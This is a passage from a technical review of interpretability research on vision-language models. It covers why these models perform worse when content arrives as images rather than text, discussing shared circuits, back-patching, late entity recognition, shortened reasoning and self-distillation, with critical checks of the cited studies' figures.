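The measured overlap also depends on what counts as a shared component. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) counts neurons that become active on reasoning tasks and finds that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B share 4,703 of 6,312, or 74.5 percent. This overlap is compatible with nearly separate circuits, because an active neuron may contribute nothing to the task.

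### Short answers and the 80 percent threshold

All five tasks have one-word answers. Arithmetic answers can have several digits, which the models produce one at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues scored only the first. Their circuit for 56 + 14 covers how the model produces the 7 in 70, but not the 0. None of the circuits covers a written chain of reasoning, so the results may not apply to printed exam questions that a model solves step by step. Pixtral also got only about a quarter of the arithmetic problems right in either form, so its arithmetic circuits are for a task it mostly fails.

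The 80 percent threshold leaves up to a fifth of the preference unexplained. The two versions may share the components responsible for the rest. A higher threshold would include more of those components, but also more that matter little.

Average faithfulness can be unreliable because each prompt's score is a ratio. When LD and LD₀ are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit of 31 connections that missed perfect faithfulness by 0.267, while a larger circuit for the same sentence missed it by about 80. Nikankin and colleagues averaged such ratios over their test prompts, so a few prompts on which the model barely distinguishes the two answers could distort their result.

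### Later tests with speech, spatial scenes and image regions

The closest replication uses speech instead of images. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two models short statements as text or synthetic speech and asked questions with two possible answers. They used the same method and 80 percent threshold to find circuits. As before, exchanging the query or generation parts preserved performance, while exchanging the data parts lowered it to nearly the level of random components.

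With speech, the overlaps were much higher than with images, at 0.54 to 0.68 for the query positions and 0.66 to 0.89 for the generation position. One reason may be that speech contains the same words as the text, in the same order, while a picture does not. Cho and colleagues also used one circuit size per model, so unequal sizes didn't lower the scores. One of their models, Ultravox, had an overlap above 0.40 even at the data positions, yet the data parts still weren't interchangeable. Sharing many components is neither necessary nor sufficient for two circuits to be interchangeable.

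Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, compared the order of processing rather than individual components. They gave three vision-language models, including Pixtral-12B, scenes of coloured shapes as images or text and asked where one object was relative to another. They then patched vectors between pairs of scenes in which the two objects had swapped places. For both images and text, patching was most effective at the data positions in the early and middle layers, then at the object names in the question in the middle layers, and finally at the last token.

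They also changed the location information in the vectors for the object names. At the most effective layer, this reversed between 75 and 94 percent of the answers about images, depending on the model, and between 54 and 87 percent of those about text. The later stages therefore use similar information for images and text, as the exchange of circuit parts also suggests, though different heads could be processing it. In a behavioural test of ten models by Song and colleagues, every model did better with the images than with the descriptions. Images need different processing from text at the data positions, but that processing can work very well.

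Some components that matter for images operate while the model writes its answer. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to give the coordinates of an object described in words. They ranked attention heads by how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the right part of the image, then switched off the top 20, about 2 percent of all heads. Accuracy fell by up to 80 points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. In the four models they compared, switching off heads that earlier research had linked to text retrieval reduced accuracy much less than switching off the image heads.

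This finding limits how far we can generalise the result that generation components are interchangeable. If models had many spare components for finding objects, losing 20 heads shouldn't matter so much. Writing coordinates, unlike choosing a one-word answer, may depend on a few specialised heads. Park and colleagues also found that the heads identified in one model were important in other models with the same language model but a different image encoder. The heads' role in processing images may therefore build on something they already did for text.

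### Image training that changes text retrieval

Even if images and text use different components, training on one can change how a model processes the other. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text prompts that listed coloured shapes, assigned an item to each shape, and asked which item went with a colour. For example, if the circle is red and goes with item A, the answer for "red" is item A. The model learned to do this perfectly with up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent with more than eight.

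They then continued training with images of the shapes instead of the written list, and finally with a mix of 20 percent image prompts and 80 percent text prompts. No prompt had more than eight shapes. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent.

Patching between specially constructed pairs of prompts showed that the model had changed its method. Before the image training, it relied on order. If red was in the first pair, it retrieved the item that belonged to the first pair. Afterwards it mostly matched by content, linking red to the circle and the circle to its item. Matching by content still works when the list is longer than any in training, whereas matching by order would require positions the model has never learned to use, such as the twentieth.

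Images also make the input longer, which could have helped by itself. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained the text-only model further with meaningless tokens inserted into the lists, and its accuracy on long lists rose to 57.5 percent. Longer inputs could therefore explain more than half of the original gain. But the model with image training reached 83.6 percent when it also received the meaningless tokens, so the images still added 26 points.

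They suggest that models rely less on order with images because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. But in their task, the context is a sequence of images with one object each, so the order of the objects was still available. Shuffling the images, or putting all the shapes in one picture, would test the explanation more directly.

Released models show a similar but less even pattern. On a text-only task that required two lookups in a long list of facts, Qwen3 averaged 48.2 percent and Qwen3-VL 63.5 percent, while Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL were almost equal (30.6 and 30.8). In all three generations tested, the vision-language version relied more on content relative to order than the text-only version, with the ratio rising from 1.82 to 2.46 for Qwen3 and from 1.38 to 1.50 for Qwen2. The two versions of a model may differ in more than their training on images, so this comparison is weaker evidence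 than the controlled experiment. It still raises the possibility that the text circuits Nikankin and colleagues found in Qwen2-7B-VL are not the ones the language model had before it was trained on images. Finding the circuits for the same text prompts in the original Qwen2 would show how much they changed.

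## Image content that becomes usable too late in the layers

At each layer, the question's tokens can take from the image only what the visual tokens contain at that layer. If a visual token starts to resemble the word "banana" only at layer 30, but most of the image information has already reached the question and the answer position by layer 25, the resemblance comes too late to help. Nikankin and colleagues think this is why models usually do worse on the image versions of their five tasks. When they swapped parts of the text and image circuits, only the parts that process the picture or the word list failed in the other version, so they examined how the vectors at those positions change from layer to layer.

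### Similarity to the matching text

For each matched pair, they compared each visual token with every token of the word list or description at the same layer and kept the highest cosine similarity. The layer's score is the average of these highest values. Suppose a picture has two visual tokens and the list has two text tokens. If one visual token has similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to the text tokens, and the other has 0.5 and 0.2, the score is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4.

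The score rose gradually with depth. It usually became high only after much of the image information had moved to later positions, though in Gemma-3-12B it was high through most of the layers.

This curve can't show that late alignment lowers accuracy. Visual tokens made of random noise also become similar to text in deep layers, and comparing images only with text from the same layer can make alignment look later than it is. A better test is to change when alignment happens and see whether the answers improve.

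### Back-patching

Back-patching gives a model's early layers the visual token vectors that it normally has only in later layers. In the best setting for Gemma-3-12B on counting, Nikankin and colleagues run the model on a picture of bananas and save the vectors at all visual positions around layer 36. They then run the same picture again and overwrite the vectors around layer 5 with the saved ones. The run then continues as usual, so from about layer 5 the question's tokens can draw on visual tokens that have already been through some 36 layers. The method needs no training. The researchers moved one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time.

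Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 points across three models and five tasks, closing about 32 percent of the gap to text. Pixtral-12B's gain of 17.8 points on judging the mood of a scene raises this average considerably; the other 14 results average 3.7 points. On factual recall, Qwen2-7B-VL gained 0.3 points, Gemma 1.8 and Pixtral 2.4. Together, these gains closed only about 8 percent of the gap on that task. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising an entity may require better processing at the question's positions, which back-patching doesn't change directly.

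### Searching for the best layers

The reported gains come from the best pair of layers for each model and task. Nikankin and colleagues describe a search over 575 pairs of Gemma's 48 layers, with up to three window sizes per pair. Seven of the 15 best settings they list lie outside the range they describe, so the actual search was probably wider. They also don't mention measuring the gain on different prompts from the ones they used to choose the layers.

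A search this large can produce apparent gains by chance. Suppose a setting randomly turns 5 percent of answers from wrong to right and another 5 percent from right to wrong. With the 383 pictures used to test Qwen and Gemma on counting, the measured change would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of several hundred such settings could easily show a gain of 3 or 4 points, as large as many of the reported gains.

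A larger test gives better evidence that back-patching works. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best layers here too, but with 3,000 questions the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so luck in the search probably can't explain gains this large.

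### The control with text

Back-patching also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, and the extra processing could help by itself. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the word lists and descriptions in the text prompts. They reasoned that any gain there must come from the extra processing, because the content is already text. Text gained less than images in roughly 79 percent of cases. The main exceptions were factual recall in Qwen and Gemma, where text gained more in over half of the layer pairs.

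The control favours images in two ways. Qwen and Gemma already got 97 to 99 percent of the text prompts right on arithmetic and mood, so text had almost no room to improve there. A layer pair also counts in favour of images when patching hurt both versions but hurt the image version less. That may happen often, because in several models text tokens change much more between layers than visual tokens do, so moving text tokens to the wrong layer probably does more damage.

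Repeating the patch further tests whether extra processing explains the benefit. Nikankin and colleagues repeated it up to ten times, and accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. If the patch helped only by adding processing, a second round might be expected to help too. But they think each round also moves the vectors further from anything the early layers received in training, which could hide such a benefit.

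If the gains come from earlier alignment, they should be largest for the layer pairs that most increase the visual tokens' similarity to text. Gemma's results are weak evidence for this, since its largest gains were on counting, arithmetic and mood, and the best destinations for those tasks were layers 3 to 5, where similarity to text was still fairly low. Plotting gain against increase in similarity for all layer pairs would be a much stronger test.

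### Printed words in Qwen3-VL

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, tested when printed text in an image becomes usable in the model's layers. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about short passages shown as images, with letters 15 pixels tall. On questions whose answer appeared in the model's own transcript of the image, it answered 66.4 percent correctly from the transcript but only 55.7 percent from the image.

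Shi blocked attention from the question and answer to the passage, starting at different layers, to find the layers at which the answer depends on the passage. The answer depended on the passage from layer 14 to layer 30 of 36 when the passage was an image, and from layer 12 to layer 28 when it was text. The logit lens could decode the printed words only from layer 24 onward, and the share it decoded reached half its peak at layer 30. By layer 30, the answer position had taken in about 81 percent of what it took from the image.

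The timing hypothesis predicts this order of events, but back-patching didn't help. In one test, Shi moved visual tokens from layers 16–28 to layers 8–16. The best of 22 combinations lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which is one question out of 57, and the worst lowered it by 21 points. In another test, with 254 questions, moving visual tokens from layers 30–34, where the words are readable, to layers 12–20 lowered accuracy by between 13.8 and 32.7 points.

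Late readability also didn't predict performance. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 61 percent of the image's contribution came before the words were readable, and in the 32B version 99 percent did, yet the two models lost almost the same accuracy when working from the image instead of their transcripts (13.9 and 14.0 points). In the 8B model, the logit lens decoded the answer's words from the visual tokens equally well whether or not the model answered correctly. Since the model often answers correctly, it must be able to use printed words in a form the logit lens can't read. The layer at which words become decodable may therefore be a poor measure of when they become usable.

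### Recognising an entity and recalling a fact

Timing should matter most when a model has to do two things in order. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff and colleagues give the example of showing a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asking which country it is in. The answer is Argentina.

When the prompt contains the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", the language model can start recalling facts about the glacier immediately. Earlier research on text models found that MLPs in the early layers add facts about a named entity to the residual stream at the tokens of its name. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant fact to the final position. With a photograph, the model must first identify the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early MLPs have already run, and they don't run again in the same pass. The model might therefore be able to name the glacier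 when asked and still give the wrong country.

Venhoff and colleagues call this a two-hop problem. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had already described the same two steps in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They tested models only on people, landmarks, logos and paintings that the models could name from the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3 percent of the questions about these correctly when given the name and 27.6 percent when given the picture. When the question asked for a person's spouse or parent, models often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if they had finished only the first step.

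### Fourteen models compared

Venhoff and colleagues built a pool of 15,000 questions about entities in Wikipedia images and tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions about entities it had identified correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with and without a request to reason first. The text scores for adapter and cross-attention models come from the original language model, and those for native models come from the model itself.

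| Model | Type | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
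| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with images. Four of the 11 lost 2 to 4 points, and with 1,000 questions the smallest of these losses could be due to chance. The four LLaVA models lost between 11 and 18 points, and Pixtral-Large lost 12.

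Discarding misidentified images could leave an unrepresentative sample, and for Pixtral-12B it removed about 24 percent of the images. Venhoff and colleagues checked 100 of the discarded images by hand and found no bias towards any kind of subject. Most of the rejected answers were too general or worded differently from the expected name, such as "Jackson County" for City Point, Wisconsin. In others, the model confused similar things, such as two ocean liners. However, a model that can name the glacier when asked to may identify it less fully when asked only for its country.

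### The missing early site

Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers involved in recall. They added noise to the vectors for the entity's name or for the image, and used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention and MLP sublayer contributed to the change in the output. In every text model, the largest estimated contributions came from two sites: early layers at the tokens of the name, and middle to late layers at the final position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same two sites when the entity appeared in an image. The three LLaVA models tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B) had only the site in the middle to late layers.

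For each model, this analysis used 100 questions that the model answered correctly. The LLaVA models recalled those facts without the early site, so that site can't be essential for every fact. Applying the same method to the questions they got wrong would show whether the failures look different inside the models.

### Inserting recalled facts from the text model

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the missing early step causes errors. For each LLaVA model, they selected 100 questions that the model got wrong and its original language model got right. They ran the language model on the entity's name and saved the outputs of its early MLPs at the name's tokens. They then inserted these outputs into the vision-language model while it processed the photograph. No position in a photograph corresponds to the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", so they used gradients to choose the position where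 the insertion should most favour the language model's answer.

This corrected 35 percent of the answers on average. Inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16 percent, and back-patching corrected 13 percent.

Given the random result, almost half of the 35 percent doesn't depend on finding the right position. The inserted vectors may already encode "Argentina", and later layers may be able to read it from many positions. Or almost any disturbance may correct some answers, since every answer in the test started out wrong. Inserting the outputs for a landmark in another country would help decide between these explanations. Back-patching did no better than random insertion, so this experiment provides no evidence that back-patching makes recall work.

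The 19-point advantage of the chosen position is too large to be chance, but the procedure favours that position. Venhoff and colleagues picked it using the language model's answer, which was always correct here, and reported the best of several layer ranges. They also inserted the output of that model's early MLPs, which already contains the recalled facts. The experiment therefore shows that LLaVA's later layers can use facts the language model has recalled, but not that LLaVA's own early MLPs would have recalled them if it had recognised the glacier sooner. Inserting a representation of the glacier before those MLPs would test that.

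The back-patching settings may also have been poor. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-MORE-8B, the vectors came from layers 6 to 16, where the entity may not yet be clear. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they went into layers 13 to 23, after the early layers that matter for recall. These fixed ranges may understate the gain from back-patching, though Nikankin and colleagues may have overstated it by searching over many layers.

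### When the entity's identity arrives

Venhoff and colleagues used linear probes to find out at which layer the models recognise what an image shows. They took 2,500 images from 50 categories and generated a factual question about each. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at the question's tokens and trained a probe to predict the category. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle to late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high from the start.

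These probes show when information about the image reaches the question, but not when the visual tokens first contain it. Telling 50 categories apart is also easier than identifying one particular glacier.

In a more direct test of the visual tokens, Cohen and colleagues ran a model on a picture of one entity, such as LeBron James, and replaced all the visual tokens at one layer with those from a picture of another, such as the Spotify logo. When they replaced the tokens at any layer up to 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the new entity. At about layer 20, it switched to naming the original one, because information about the original entity had already passed from the visual tokens to other tokens. The switch came at layer 24 in a version of LLaVA-MORE with a CLIP encoder, and at layer 17 in an otherwise similar version with a SigLIP encoder.

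Image content transferred seven layers earlier in the SigLIP version than in the CLIP version. If late transfer caused poor recall, the SigLIP version should have had a clearly smaller gap between text and images, but its gap was 17.6 points, compared with 16.3 for the CLIP version. The comparison is rough because the two versions recognised different sets of entities.

Cohen and colleagues also froze the visual tokens, keeping them in their input state through layer 20. The SigLIP version could still name nearly half of the entities it normally recognised, so the encoder had already supplied enough information to identify those. If a model can recall more when it identifies an entity early, the gap should be smaller for these entities. Cohen and colleagues compared entities that the model could name with the visual tokens frozen before layer 5 to those that needed more processing:

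| Model | Identified | Text | Image | Drop in points | Share of text accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE, CLIP | Early | 44.2 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 41% |
| LLaVA-MORE, CLIP | Late | 34.7 | 19.2 | 15.4 | 45% |
| LLaVA-MORE, SigLIP | Early | 41.7 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 44% |
| LLaVA-MORE, SigLIP | Late | 33.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 50% |

Accuracy dropped by more percentage points for the entities that the models identified early. As a share of text accuracy, the drop was slightly smaller for these entities, so early identification helps only slightly at best. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens contain the information early, but that it reaches the question only in the middle layers.

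The early MLPs don't recall facts directly at the visual tokens, as they do at the tokens of a name, possibly because of the form of the visual vectors. In several adapter models, visual tokens enter the decoder resembling text vectors from layer 8 or 16, and MLPs in the first few layers may not respond to such vectors. If so, the visual tokens would be unsuited to the early layers even if they contained the entity's identity from the start. Back-patching replaces them with vectors from even later layers, which could explain why it improves factual recall so little.

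*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a link between late-forming answers and errors in one model. Across the seven models tested, average accuracy fell from 84.7 percent with the entity's name to 42.1 percent with its picture. The test included only questions that a model could answer when given both the name and the picture, which favours the text version. In LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the researchers applied the logit lens at the final position of multiple-choice questions. The option the model chose gained probability earlier when it was correct, while options that gained most of their probability after layers 15–25 were often wrong. This is only a correlation, and uncertainty from any cause could also delay the model's choice.

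### Writing the name before answering

If a model writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers, its early layers can process the name like any other name in text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before answering. The image prompt asked the model to describe the picture, identify the entity and recall facts about it. The text prompt asked only for background knowledge and an answer.

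Accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points with images and 3.9 points with text. The gap between image and text accuracy closed completely for Pixtral-12B and almost completely for Pixtral-Large. It halved for LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 16 points to 8. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse with images, a drop that Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

The results for individual models fit the timing hypothesis less well than the average does. Under that hypothesis, models that recognise entities late should benefit most from writing the name. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had high probe accuracy from the first layers and a gap of only 2 points, gained 15 points with images. LLaVA-MORE-8B, which recognised entities late and had a gap of 18 points, gained only 5, and its text model gained just as much. Weaker models may reason too poorly to benefit. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though, the request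 to describe and reason must have helped in some way other than making up for late recognition.

Venhoff and colleagues measured only final accuracy, so their results don't show whether the models wrote the correct name. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, examined the written reasoning of four newer models, including Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,257 questions about entities in images. On average, 76.3 percent of the wrong answers came after the model misidentified the entity. When Min and colleagues gave the models the entity's name instead of the image, they answered 84.9 percent of those questions correctly.

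Most of these models' errors therefore come from the recognition step, which Venhoff and colleagues excluded from their benchmark. Late recall could cause at most the remaining quarter, and some of those errors must come from facts the models don't know.

Distinctive details improved recognition much more than general descriptions of the image. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led a model to the wrong entity and inserted a sentence just before the model's first wrong guess. A general description raised the rate of correct answers by 2.1 points, while a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3.

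### Two accounts of Gemma 3

Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate circuits for images and text in Gemma-3-12B, while Venhoff and colleagues found that the same model recalls facts with the same sublayers for both. The unit of analysis can explain this difference, because a sublayer contains thousands of neurons. If the MLP in layer 3 used one group of neurons for names and another for photographs, Venhoff and colleagues would find that the model used the same sublayer, and Nikankin and colleagues would find no overlap. Shared sublayers therefore don't establish that the model uses the same mechanism.

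The size of the gap differs between the two studies, and a difference in units can't explain that. On factual recall, Nikankin and colleagues measured Gemma's accuracy at 80.7 percent with text and 66.5 percent with images, while Venhoff and colleagues measured 40 percent with both. Venhoff and colleagues asked harder and more varied questions than Nikankin and colleagues, who asked only about athletes' sports, musicians' instruments and the countries of landmarks. More importantly, Venhoff and colleagues removed images that the model had misidentified, and Nikankin and colleagues did not. Much of the 14-point gap may therefore come from failure to recognise the person or landmark. That would also explain why back-patching recovered only 1.8 points of it. If Gemma already recognises most entities early, moving its visual tokens to earlier layers would correct little. Measuring the gap again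 without the misidentified images in Nikankin and colleagues' test would check this explanation.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, studied individual features in the 4B version of Gemma 3. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP's output using a few features that people can interpret. Features that combined a visual pattern with its meaning appeared only in the higher layers.

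This seems to conflict with the early recognition that Venhoff and colleagues found, and with the experiment in which images optimised to match a word at layer 1 of the same 4B model were often recognisable. But a probe can distinguish a glacier from a dog using purely visual features, even if none of them also responds to the word "glacier". Yang and colleagues also relied on experts to interpret the features, so failing to find a combined feature is weaker evidence than finding one. The 4B and 12B models may also differ.

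### Training on images

Venhoff and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognise entities early if they train on enough images, either from the start or in a long later phase. On their benchmark, none of the five native models lost more than 4 points. The only adapter models that did as well were the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which trained on over 4 trillion tokens of images and text after their language models were complete. The amount of training on images may therefore matter more than whether it begins at the start. Adapter models also vary widely on printed questions. In *VISTA-Bench*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.7 points when text questions were shown as images, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 25.5.

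These comparisons are between finished models, which also differ in their encoders, language models, data and image resolution. The LLaVA models are also weaker in many other ways. Only five of the 14 models had their internals examined, so the evidence for a link between training and early recognition comes from three LLaVA models, one Qwen and one Gemma.

Extensive training on images does not close every gap either. Qwen3-VL also had a long phase of training on images and text, yet all four sizes that Shi tested answered 11 to 14 points worse from images of passages than from their own transcripts. Gemma-3-12B, which showed no loss on factual recall, answered 7.1 points worse. To test whether earlier recognition improves factual recall or the use of printed text, researchers could train one language model on increasing amounts of image data and measure probe accuracy and both abilities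 at each stage.

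## Shorter reasoning when the question is an image

Several models recalled facts about images more accurately when prompted to reason in writing first. A model that writes less reasoning for an image than for the same question as text may therefore get the image version wrong, even though it can read every word. Sun and colleagues argue that this "reasoning collapse" is the main cause of the gap on printed questions.

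### Output lengths and one word problem

Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters when the question was text and 32 when it was an image. Pixtral-12B averaged 115 for text and 23 for images. The prompt required markers around the answer that take up 17 characters, so a 32-character response has room for little besides the answer.

In one GSM8K problem, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks the first 4 miles in one hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. The task is to find how fast she must walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. Given this problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that the whole hike should take 12/4 = 3 hours. That leaves 3 − 2 = 1 hour for the remaining 12 − 6 = 6 miles, so she must walk them at 6 miles per hour. Given the same problem as an image, the model wrote only "12".

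Written steps help because each one becomes input for the next. Once the model has written "3 hours", it only has to subtract 2 from it. Without written steps, it must do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers before it writes the first digit. A direct answer also makes less use of the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, a 2026 study that blocked access to the image at different stages, found that direct answers got worse only when the question's tokens lost access, while step-by-step answers also got worse when the answer's tokens lost access.

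Sun and colleagues give average lengths for only two of their seven models. They also give the length of the written solution to Marissa's problem as 618 characters, the same as the average, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Pixtral's results show that a difference in length needn't produce a gap in accuracy. Pixtral wrote five times as much for text, but it solved fewer than a tenth of the GSM8K problems in either form and did slightly better with images. Even the 115 characters it wrote for text are probably too few for most of the calculations.

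The prompt may be part of the cause. It told the models to enclose "only the final answer" between the markers, which could also mean to write nothing else. If Qwen3-VL-8B follows this instruction differently for images and text, a clearer request for reasoning should make the two outputs similar in length.

### What kinds of errors increase

To find out what goes wrong, Sun and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the data. GPT-5.2 described 1,000 errors and produced 415 labels. It then revised the labels as it went through more errors, until 50 in a row needed no new label. A person reviewed every proposed change, and an expert grouped the labels into seven categories. The researchers used these categories to classify 4,195 errors from five datasets, with at most 150 for each combination of model and dataset.

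Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of errors on text and 16.7 percent on images, and the share of format errors rose from 5.9 to 8.0 percent. The shares of conceptual errors (wrong facts) and reasoning errors (wrong inferences) hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images don't impair a model's knowledge or logic but make it write out fewer of the steps that would help it catch arithmetic mistakes.

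These percentages are shares of errors, however, so they can stay constant even when the number of errors rises. If a model makes 100 errors on text and 200 on images, and half are conceptual each time, conceptual errors double from 50 to 100 while their share stays at 50 percent. The constant shares therefore don't show that knowledge is as accessible from images as from text.

The mix of datasets could also explain the rise in calculation errors. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 85 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong as text and about 914 wrong as images. Most errors on GSM8K are calculation errors, so if GSM8K made up a larger share of the sampled image errors than of the text errors, the overall share of calculation errors would rise even if the share within each dataset stayed the same.

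A wrong answer without any reasoning is also hard to classify. When the model writes only "12" for Marissa's problem, it may have misread a number, set up the problem wrongly or made an arithmetic error. The coding scheme has no category for misread words or digits. Coders are instructed to rarely use the closest category, misreading the question, and to count any error involving numbers as a calculation error. Some of the extra calculation errors may therefore be reading errors.

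To check the coding, Sun and colleagues compared labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a sample of 50 errors. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance. The people and GPT-5.2 agreed on 75.0 percent of the errors, with a kappa of 0.57, which implies that they would agree on about 42 percent by chance. Kappa was 0.69 between the people and Claude, and 0.64 between the two models. All three agreed on 68.2 percent. These percentages match whole numbers of errors out of 44, not 50, so the comparison probably left out six. The coders had the most trouble telling conceptual errors from reasoning errors. This matters little for the claim that both stayed level, because confusing the two doesn't change their combined share.

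### Training on the model's own solutions

If the model can solve a problem as text but skips the steps when the problem is an image, its text solutions can serve as training data. Sun and colleagues call this self-distillation. They gave the model training questions as text, kept the responses with correct final answers, and trained the model to produce each response from an image of its question. They froze the image encoder and adapted the language model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The training needed only about 7,000 examples and two or three hours on one graphics processor.

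After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.09 percent of the test problems as text and 92.72 percent as images. Before training, it solved 30.71 percent as images. The table shows some of the other results, with accuracy in percent and the gap between text and images in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Images, before | Images, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
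| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 71.0 | 72.7 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 71.0 | 71.7 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 33.9 | 68.0 | 25.9 | 7.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | MMLU | MMLU | 33.9 | 72.5 | 25.9 | 1.5 |

The gap between text and image accuracy can narrow because text accuracy falls. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU raised its accuracy on MMLU images by only 0.7 points but narrowed the gap by about 7. Its text accuracy must therefore have fallen from 78.4 to about 72 percent, although Sun and colleagues write that all models maintained or improved their text performance.

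InternVL3-8B improved on both image and text input. After training on images of GSM8K problems, its accuracy on MMLU as text rose from 59.8 to 75.2 percent. Training on grade-school arithmetic can't have taught it the law or medicine that MMLU covers, so the model probably already contained the knowledge needed for many of the questions but had failed to reason towards the answers or to state them in the required format. The training seems to have changed how the model answers questions in general, not only how it responds to images.

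Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on all of its text solutions, right or wrong. It then scored 91.3 percent on images, compared with 92.6 percent after the same training on correct solutions only. They take this as a sign that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. But the model solves about 94 percent of the GSM8K test problems as text, so the unfiltered training set probably contained few wrong solutions.

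Lau and colleagues tried nearly the same training method on harder mathematics, using only problems that the model had solved as text but failed as images. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images of MATH-500 problems rose from 70.9 to 77.1 percent. But it fell from 30.6 to 24.1 percent on EMMA, a benchmark of science, mathematics and coding questions with figures, and from 51.2 to 48.5 percent on MATH-Vision. Sun and colleagues found no such forgetting. Lau and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, which usually causes more forgetting than LoRA.

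### Training only the image encoder

Self-distillation could work without fixing the original cause of the gap. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not fully causal and that other mechanisms could contribute. The experiment has no version trained on the same images with only the final answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the written steps and how much from practice with printed problems.

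Their comparison of which parts to train makes the cause less clear. Accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.71 percent to 92.72 percent after training only the language model, 92.57 percent after training both the language model and the image encoder, and 85.29 percent after training only the image encoder. Training only the encoder therefore produced 88 percent of the gain from training only the language model, even though it left the language model's weights unchanged.

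So the language model could solve most of the printed problems without retraining once it received different visual tokens. The new tokens may represent the words and numbers more clearly, which would mean the original tokens represented them poorly. But the training targets were written solutions, so the encoder may instead have learned to produce vectors that prompt the language model to write one, much as a typed request would. Comparing output lengths before and after encoder training could help distinguish these explanations, particularly if some of the images came with a request for a one-word answer.

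### Gaps that remain when the outputs are equally long

Lau and colleagues provide a more direct test of the suppression account, because they explicitly told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the average number of tokens each model wrote and its accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Tokens, text | Tokens, image | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 707 | 690 | 45.1 | 37.3 |
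| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 548 | 519 | 50.9 | 39.9 |
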